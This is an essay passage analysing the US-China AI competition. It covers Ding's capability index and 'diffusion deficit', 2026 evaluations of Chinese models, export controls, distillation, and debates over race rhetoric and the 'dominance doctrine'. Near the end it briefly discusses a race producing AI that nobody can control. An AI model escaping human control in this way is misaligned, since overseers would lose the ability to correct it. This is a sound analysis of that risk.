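In June 2019 Ding testified before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. He described an "AI abstraction problem" in which people use "AI" for so many different things that a statement about who leads in it may mean very little. He broke capability down by scientific inputs and outputs, by layers of the industry from chips up to finished applications, and by subfields such as computer vision and language processing, rather than combining everything into one score. He still judged the United States ahead in research quality, in the foundational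 layers and in key subfields.

The size of America's lead in AI talent depends on how experts are defined. China had 13% of the world's AI practitioners and the United States had 26%, a lead of two to one, but under a narrower definition of experts the shares were 2% and 41%, a lead of about twenty to one. The first pair matches the figures Ding labelled "Number of AI experts" in 2018. Using the second pair instead would have a small effect on the index, giving China about 16 and the United States about 34, because the expert count makes up an eighth of it.

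Ding's later work focused even less on who invents most. In *China's Challenges and Capabilities in Human Capital for General-Purpose Technologies*, Ding (2023) distinguished a country's capacity to innovate from its capacity to diffuse innovations. He sorted the indicators in the Global Innovation Index, a United Nations agency's ranking of countries, into those two groups and averaged each country's ranks within each group, so a lower number is better.

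| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Innovation capacity | 13.8 | 11.9 |
| Diffusion capacity | 47.2 | 26.9 |

China was nearly level with the United States on innovation but far behind on diffusion, a gap Ding called a "diffusion deficit". Chinese consumers had taken to mobile payments, but Chinese businesses were slow to adopt industrial robots and smart sensors. In AI, Ding counted 29 universities in China and 159 in the United States that employed at least one researcher who had published at a leading AI conference. He set the bar low because a country that wants AI in every industry needs many competent engineers more than a few famous ones.

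Ding pointed to the Soviet Union, whose strength in invention had led Western analysts to overrate it after the Second World War. He made the case at greater length in *The diffusion deficit in scientific and technological power* (2024), and his book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* followed the same year. On the Sinica Podcast, he summarised the book's thesis, saying that leadership in industrial revolutions depends less on creating "the most brilliant Silicon Valleys" than on building good channels for diffusion.

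The distinction is useful, but the numbers are only suggestive. Ding decided which indicators belonged in which group. China is also much poorer per person than the United States, so one would expect its ordinary businesses to rank lower on average, though its best firms may still adopt AI quickly. His evidence concerns long-run economic growth, and he told the commission that it had less bearing on military power or control of supply chains, so it can't settle which country will first build a dangerous system.

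### The gap in 2026

Analysts can now compare how well models perform instead of adding up inputs. Epoch AI, a research group, combines results from many tests into one capability score for each model. By that measure, every model at the frontier from 2023 to the end of 2025 was American. Chinese models were an average of 7 months behind, with a range of 4 to 14 months.

Stanford University's 2026 AI Index is harder to reconcile with this. According to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* (2026), the researchers found that the gap had "effectively closed". American and Chinese models had traded the lead since early 2025, and in March 2026 the best American model was ahead by 2.7%.

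Part of the difference is that a gap of a few percent in test scores can amount to many months. In Epoch AI's data, the Chinese company DeepSeek's V3.2 model of December 2025 scored 144.6, only 5% below the 152.0 of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which came out ten days later. But it also scored below o3, which OpenAI had released in April. The delay in months is easier to interpret than the gap in scores. The Stanford researchers also saw the lead switch between the countries, while Epoch AI did not, and that must be due to the tests they used.

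Later evidence is mostly consistent with a gap of several months. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reported that CAISI, the US government's testing centre, examined DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind. On 16 July the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which beat Anthropic's and OpenAI's leading models in a test of building web interfaces. Axios greatly overstated that result in its headline, *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). British and American government testers found the model significantly below the newest leading models at cyberattack tasks in their joint *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi guessed that it was six months behind overall, and at least four, but added that "the months are denser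 now", meaning that the same delay is a larger difference in ability when progress speeds up.

Ding's "half" measured a share of inputs, so a lag of four to nine months doesn't show that it was wrong, but it was a poor guide to how far behind Chinese models would be. His remark that Chinese researchers could quickly replicate the most advanced algorithms developed anywhere in the world was a better guide. By most of these measures, China had still not fully caught up in 2026, six years after the date Eric Schmidt gave in his summary of its plan.

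### Chips, data and research since 2018

Ding's judgement about hardware has held up best. He called chips a potential bottleneck and thought that catching up might take China a long time, "if it happens at all". His index did not include the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, which Epoch AI estimates at about 3.6 × 10²⁴ for DeepSeek-V3.1 and about 6.6 × 10²⁵, or 18 times as many, for GPT-5, released the same month. The GPT-5 figure is speculative, but even a large error would leave a wide gap.

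American policy has tightened the bottleneck. In 2018 Ding could already point to a ban on selling powerful Intel chips for Chinese supercomputers, and since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. Feith (2026), in *AI and the American Dream*, told a Senate committee that these controls were important to preserving America's advantages. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, named them in November as one reason Chinese models might slip to nine months behind. Ahmed also cited China's still immature chip industry and a crackdown on distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

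The controls have plausibly slowed Chinese developers, but nobody has measured by how much. Epoch AI's comparison begins in 2023, after the controls did, so it has no earlier period for comparison. American companies also have more money for chips. And if Chinese developers are only seven months behind despite an 18-fold difference in training computation, they must be making up for much of that difference in other ways.

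Distillation may be one of those ways. A joint report by the chairmen of two US House committees (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026) concluded that much of China's apparent progress depends on capabilities extracted from American models, and that American firms help supply the training data. The chairmen want tougher measures against China, and "much" is imprecise. But if they are even partly right, valuable data has been flowing from America to China, which is hard to reconcile with Lee's claim that China has a data advantage. Zwetsloot and colleagues were right to doubt that claim. They were also right that discovery wasn't over, since the large language models of 2026 came from years of further research.

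Lee's forecast that China would come close to matching America has proved more accurate than his reasons for it. Ding's view that Chinese research lacked fundamental innovation now needs qualifying, at least as a prediction about what Chinese laboratories could build. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) cites Stanford's count of 50 notable models for the United States and 30 for China, and reports that China leads in publications. The United States leads in private investment, at $285.9 billion, so the 2017 figures that put Chinese startups ahead were a poor predictor of later investment.

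### Chinese models in American companies

Few people in 2018 predicted that American companies would build products on Chinese AI. Many Chinese developers now release open-weight models, which anyone can download, modify and run. Smalley (2026), in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House*, reported that Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which owns the coding tool Cursor, were using such models for customer assistance, coding projects and taking inventory. The House Homeland Security Committee attributed the models' spread to low cost, easy customisation and performance close to the frontier. The committee called their use widespread but hard to track. The three companies suggest that serious American businesses find the models good enough, but they are weak evidence of how many do.

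The committee's chairmen regard this as a Chinese strategy to make other countries dependent, and compare it with the spread of Huawei's network equipment. Ding's work on diffusion suggests another reading. If growth depends on how well a country's businesses use a technology, wherever it was invented, then American firms that quickly adopt a cheap Chinese model are showing the strength he thought China lacked. Both could be true, since a company can profit from a supplier and still come to depend on it. Dependence is less of a worry when a company has downloaded the model than when it uses the model over the internet, although it would still need someone to provide the next version.

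## Arguments and survey evidence on racing and cooperating with China

By late 2017 some researchers were worried about the word "race", including Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh at Cambridge. Their paper *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) covers the dangers of both the race narrative and an actual race. An actual race could tempt people to cut corners on safety and governance, and could make conflict more likely. The narrative is dangerous even if nobody is racing yet, because people who believe it may start racing.

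That argument assumes that officials who hear a rival is trying to dominate AI will spend more and loosen the rules, and that the rival's officials will notice and do the same. It also assumes that developers on both sides will then have less time for safety.

To see how the last step might work, suppose a company needs six months to test a new system. It will expect to finish testing and still release first if it believes its nearest rival is nine months behind, but not if it believes the rival is three months behind. The second belief could lead it to cut testing short whether or not it is true, so exaggerating China's strength could make AI less safe even if no Chinese company were trying to release first.

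In early 2018 there was good evidence only for the beginning of this chain. Talk of an AI race was spreading quickly, and people like Robert Work were using it to ask for national programmes. Some evidence suggested that each side reacted to the other, since Chinese military writers followed American plans closely, but they reacted more to programmes and budgets than to rhetoric. The claim that racing would make developers careless was plausible, but it rested on reasoning about incentives and on older arms races.

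It is also hard to tell whether talk of a race causes competition or results from it. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh accepted that the rhetoric partly reflected real changes, including competition between companies for a small pool of researchers and China's announcement of its ambitions. If real competition produces both the talk and the spending, changing the talk may not achieve much. They still wanted researchers to look for ways to describe AI development that would encourage collaboration.

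### Competition without a single race

Others objected to "arms race" as inaccurate. In April 2018, Kania, who had studied the Chinese military's plans, argued in Defense One's *The Pursuit of AI Is More Than an Arms Race* that AI is neither a weapon nor a single technology. But she thought military competition between the United States, China and Russia was clearly real, and she doubted that arms control could stop it. Although 26 countries had by then called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, she thought major militaries were unlikely to restrict themselves and compliance would be hard to verify.

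She hoped for narrower cooperation, such as common testing standards and "circuit breakers" that keep military AI under control. Her precedent was the permissive action link, a device that prevents anyone from arming or launching a nuclear weapon without authorisation. The United States developed these devices during the Cold War and later shared the technology openly. Rivals had a common interest in avoiding nuclear accidents, but AI safety may be harder to share, because a method that makes a system more reliable can also make it more useful in war.

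In *The Algorithms of August* (Foreign Policy, 2018), the political scientist Michael Horowitz predicted many AI arms races rather than a single contest between two countries. Countries and sometimes armed groups would develop or adapt algorithms for particular tasks. Private companies in North America had invested $15 billion to $23 billion in AI in 2016, more than ten times what the US government spent on unclassified AI programmes. Much of the technology would therefore be available to countries like France and Singapore. Horowitz noted that this would give more governments a stake in regulating AI, but would also give more of them a reason to act alone. If he was right, an agreement between Washington and Beijing would leave much of the problem unsolved.

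In their November 2018 review of Kai-Fu Lee's book, Zwetsloot and colleagues warned that exaggerating China's advantages would worsen a conversation that was already too zero-sum. Lee had cautioned against arms-race thinking in his last chapter, but The Economist summarised his thesis as a Chinese victory in the struggle for supremacy. The reviewers feared that governments with a Cold War mindset would field accident-prone weapons too early or let dangerous capabilities spread. They accepted competition, and favoured more basic research and action against illicit technology transfer. An essay in Foreign Affairs in April 2019 went further, arguing that the real danger for each country was the perception of a race, not the prospect of losing one.

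The Economist's headline shows how journalists read Lee but is not evidence about governments. Zwetsloot and colleagues gave no example of a state deploying unsafe AI because it had overestimated a rival. Their advice to base policy on "solid intelligence" is sound even without such an example, but that intelligence could itself be alarming.

### Graham Allison's case for alarm

Graham Allison, a Harvard scholar of international security, argued in *Is China Beating America to AI Supremacy?* (The National Interest, 2019) that most Americans wrongly believed their technological lead was unassailable. He wrote the article after a year of work with an unnamed technology leader. In his view, China was already a "full-spectrum peer competitor" in applying AI and was on course to overtake the United States within a decade. He saw complacency as the danger, because a country that thinks it can't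 lose will not make the effort needed to win.

Allison's evidence came mostly from products and markets. Chinese consumers had made $19 trillion in mobile payments in the previous year, while Americans had made less than $1 trillion. Chinese teams took the top five places in an international face-recognition contest. Chinese startups received five of every ten dollars of venture capital invested in AI in 2018, and American startups received four.

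He also made an argument about the Chinese Communist Party's motives that does not depend on these figures. The Party has to control 1.4 billion people, and AI offers it a way to do so that earlier authoritarian governments lacked. It would want AI for that purpose however politely Americans talked about the technology. This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes that better language will calm the competition.

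It does not follow that the United States is in a race it must win. A government can use AI to watch its own citizens without being first to invent anything, and a lead in mobile payments doesn't obviously threaten another country. Allison also needed to show that coming second would be very damaging, and his market figures don't support that. He acknowledged that the United States would have the advantage if progress came from breakthroughs rather than implementation. Chinese models were still some months behind American ones in 2026.

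Allison also worried about the dangers of AI. He compared machines far more intelligent than people to the atomic bomb, and recalled that the scientists and strategists who built the bomb had then worked to prevent a nuclear war. He and his critics agreed that competition was real and that the technology could be disastrous, but he expected sounding an alarm to lead to research and investment, while they expected it to lead to haste.

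### An experiment on public opinion

Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, tested how Americans respond to different messages about the competition. Baobao Zhang was a doctoral student at Yale, and Allan Dafoe directed the governance group at FHI. Zhang and Dafoe registered their analysis in advance, and the polling firm YouGov surveyed 2,000 American adults between 6 and 14 June 2018.

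All respondents first read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race was beginning, with the United States and China investing billions in AI for surveillance, autonomous weapons and other uses. The researchers then randomly assigned them to four groups of about 500 people each. One group read nothing more, and the other three read a short news article. Everyone then said how much they agreed with two statements. The first was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this might make the arms race worse. The second was that the United States should work hard to cooperate with China, even if this meant giving up some American advantages.

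| Group | Message of the article | Change in views | Correlation between the two answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | No article | – | −0.06 |
| Pro-nationalist | Invest heavily to stay ahead of China, quoting a National Security Council official | Little | −0.03 |
| Risks of an arms race | The race could lead to catastrophic war, quoting Elon Musk | Less support for military investment | −0.12 |
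| Common humanity | The same risk, quoting Stephen Hawking on using AI for everyone's good | Little | −0.01 |

On average, people weakly agreed with both statements. Support for one policy was almost unrelated to support for the other, with an overall correlation of −0.05. A correlation of −1 would mean that the more people favoured one policy, the less they favoured the other. Many Americans apparently did not see arming and cooperating as alternatives.

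The size of the one clear effect is uncertain. *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, the survey chapter from the Center for the Governance of AI, reports a 27% fall in agreement with military investment, while the report's summary describes support as "slightly" lower. The two would be consistent if the effect was 0.27 points on the agreement scale, and "slightly" is the safer description.

The cause of the effect is also unclear. Two of the articles warned of catastrophic war, but only the one quoting Musk changed people's views. Musk may have been more persuasive than Hawking, or the appeal to common humanity may have distracted readers from the policy choice. More importantly for the dispute about language, even the control group had read that an arms race was beginning, so the experiment can't show how race talk affects people who would not otherwise have heard it. It does suggest that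 adding a nationalist message to such talk has little further effect.

In another part of the survey, Zhang and Dafoe asked some people to rate American AI research and others to rate Chinese research. Forty-six percent rated America's as above average or the best in the world, and 52% said the same of China's. About a quarter didn't know.

Americans have since become more confident that China is ahead. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) found that Americans who thought one country was more advanced chose China over the United States by three to one, although many were unsure. In the same survey, 43% thought it extremely or very important for the United States to lead. But *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) found that a majority of 2,702 registered voters preferred stricter regulation even if the United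 States might lose its lead as a result.

These attitudes are weak evidence about how states behave. Voters seldom choose a government for its AI policy, and officials act on secret intelligence and lobbying as well as on polls. Swartz found that most voters favoured strict rules while President Trump and Senator Ted Cruz were warning that regulation could lose the country its lead. All these surveys were also conducted in the United States. Zhang and Dafoe planned to survey people in China later, but even that would be weak evidence about a government that does not face competitive elections.

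### What AI governance researchers took from the debate

AI governance researchers were worried about races before Ding's report. Nick Bostrom had discussed the danger in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* in November 2017, four months before Ding's report, and the paper later shared a best-paper award at a conference on AI and ethics.

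In April 2018 OpenAI, then a non-profit laboratory, published a Charter expressing concern that the last stage of AGI development could become a race without time for safety precautions. OpenAI promised that if another project that shared its values and took safety seriously came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing and help. The Charter mentions neither China nor Ding, and shows only that OpenAI shared the worry about racing. The conditions on its promise would probably have excluded a Chinese military programme.

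Reading lists are better evidence of influence. In May 2018, Remco Zwetsloot ran a two-week research camp at Yale on arms control and arms races, which he developed into a syllabus. In *Syllabus*, Zwetsloot (2018) assigned Ding's report as an introduction to China's activities, alongside the State Council plan and Kania's study of the Chinese military, and recommended ChinAI in a footnote. He also assigned part of the research agenda for the field that Dafoe published that August, in which Dafoe treated racing at the expense of safety as a serious danger. Zwetsloot acknowledged that his readings were "heavily skewed towards a Western perspective", and Ding's work was one of the few correctives available.

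Zhang and Dafoe used Ding's work more specifically, contrasting his estimate that China had about half of America's capability with the public's high opinion of Chinese research. They also cited his Foreign Affairs essay with Zwetsloot and Helen Toner for the claim that exaggeration could increase tension. A later syllabus on China (Ding, Fischer and colleagues 2020, *Syllabus*) assigned his report, the same essay and Horowitz's article, but it provides little evidence of his influence on anyone else because he helped write it.

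All these uses of Ding's work came from a small circle. Zwetsloot was about to write an essay with Ding, and Zhang and Dafoe belonged to the same group at FHI as Ding and thanked him for comments. The documents show that Ding gave colleagues who already feared a race some evidence that China was weaker than people thought, but not that he changed anyone's mind about whether to cooperate.

Some people from the same circles took the opposite approach. Transformer, citing WIRED, traces key work on the October 2022 chip export controls to officials who had overlapped at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Washington research centre, and in the White House science office. One was Jason Matheny, who had studied existential risk at FHI. Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophes, had funded CSET.

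The same fear can support export controls. In the example of the six-month test, controls that keep the rival nine months behind instead of three give the leading company time to test its system. But the company may use the extra time to build something more powerful, and the rival may respond by trying harder. Ding had called chips a potential bottleneck for China, but there is no documented link between his report and the controls.

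American policy has since shown that people who see AI as a race can disagree about whether to sell chips to China. The Biden administration restricted sales to stay ahead. Trump's adviser David Sacks defined winning as having the world run on American technology, which is a reason to sell. The Trump administration approved sales of Nvidia's powerful H200 chip to China in December 2025, with the government taking a 25% cut. Perry World House's *A Strategy of Extraction* recounts that the next month the administration began reviewing export licence applications for advanced chips case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them.

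### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

Ó hÉigeartaigh returned to the subject in May 2025 with a paper called "The Most Dangerous Fiction". The fiction is that the United States and China are already racing for a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead so large that its holder could dominate every other country. He objects to this belief because it could make the race real. In a passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025), he nonetheless calls it plausible that AI will at some point let a leader keep its advantage indefinitely.

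Transformer's May 2026 history of the race narrative draws on a paper he co-wrote, so it isn't independent support. Its most useful evidence is that Beijing has made no concerted effort to pool the country's computing power, which a serious state programme to build AGI would require. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI, but Zhipu had raised only about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. These facts are good evidence against an open Chinese crash programme, but weaker evidence about secret work or what Beijing would do if it felt threatened.

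There is more evidence now than in 2018 for the middle of Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh's chain. In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz carried a warning that a Californian bill requiring safety tests for powerful models would let China take the lead. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) describes how supporters of a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws made much the same argument in Congress in 2025. So people do use the race narrative to oppose safety rules. It is less clear whether the narrative decides the outcome, since companies have other reasons to oppose regulation and Congress did not enact the ban.

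The evidence of a Chinese reaction is weaker. The Trump administration opened its 2025 AI plan by declaring a race for global dominance. An American scholar who later attended a meeting in Shanghai told Transformer that a participant there said this line made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails. Critics of race language predict this effect, but this is one person's account.

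The best current argument for racing holds even if China is not racing today. Amadori and colleagues describe it, without endorsing it, as the "dominance doctrine". On this view, once AI systems can do most AI research themselves, the country with the best systems improves them fastest, so even a small lead keeps growing. That country can then use its AI to develop weapons and defences that no one else can match. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, has argued that a lead of "mere months" could be decisive. He proposes that, once it is clear the United States will win, it should offer China a share of the benefits in return for accepting limits. If all this is right, the United States cannot safely wait for proof that China has joined the race.

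AI systems already do much of the coding at AI companies, so the first part of the argument is more credible than it was in 2018. It is more doubtful that the lead would keep growing. Lawfare argued in a critique of the race metaphor that rivals quickly copy and distil AI knowledge, so racing ahead can speed up their progress. China's ability to stay within months of the frontier is consistent with this, although China might not keep up if AI took over the research. Abiri goes too far in treating the fall in the performance gap from 9% to 2% as proof that leads don't last, because a small gap in test scores can still mean a lag of several months.

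The dominance doctrine also assumes that the winner can control what it builds. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) identify three dangers in a race: an American loss, a war, and AI that nobody can control. Racing makes loss of control more likely because it discourages caution, and a country that wins with a system nobody can control gains nothing.

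Rendall and colleagues also explain why the argument for racing could lead to war. If Chinese leaders believed that America was about to gain a permanent advantage, they would have a strong reason to race, or even to attack first. The researchers see no sign yet that China is set on racing to superintelligence, and they want the United States to improve safety, alone and with others, without provoking China into a race. This advice is strongest if American leaders can still influence China's choice. They have less influence if Allison was right that the Party will pursue AI regardless, though wanting AI as a tool for governing China is very different from racing to build superintelligence.
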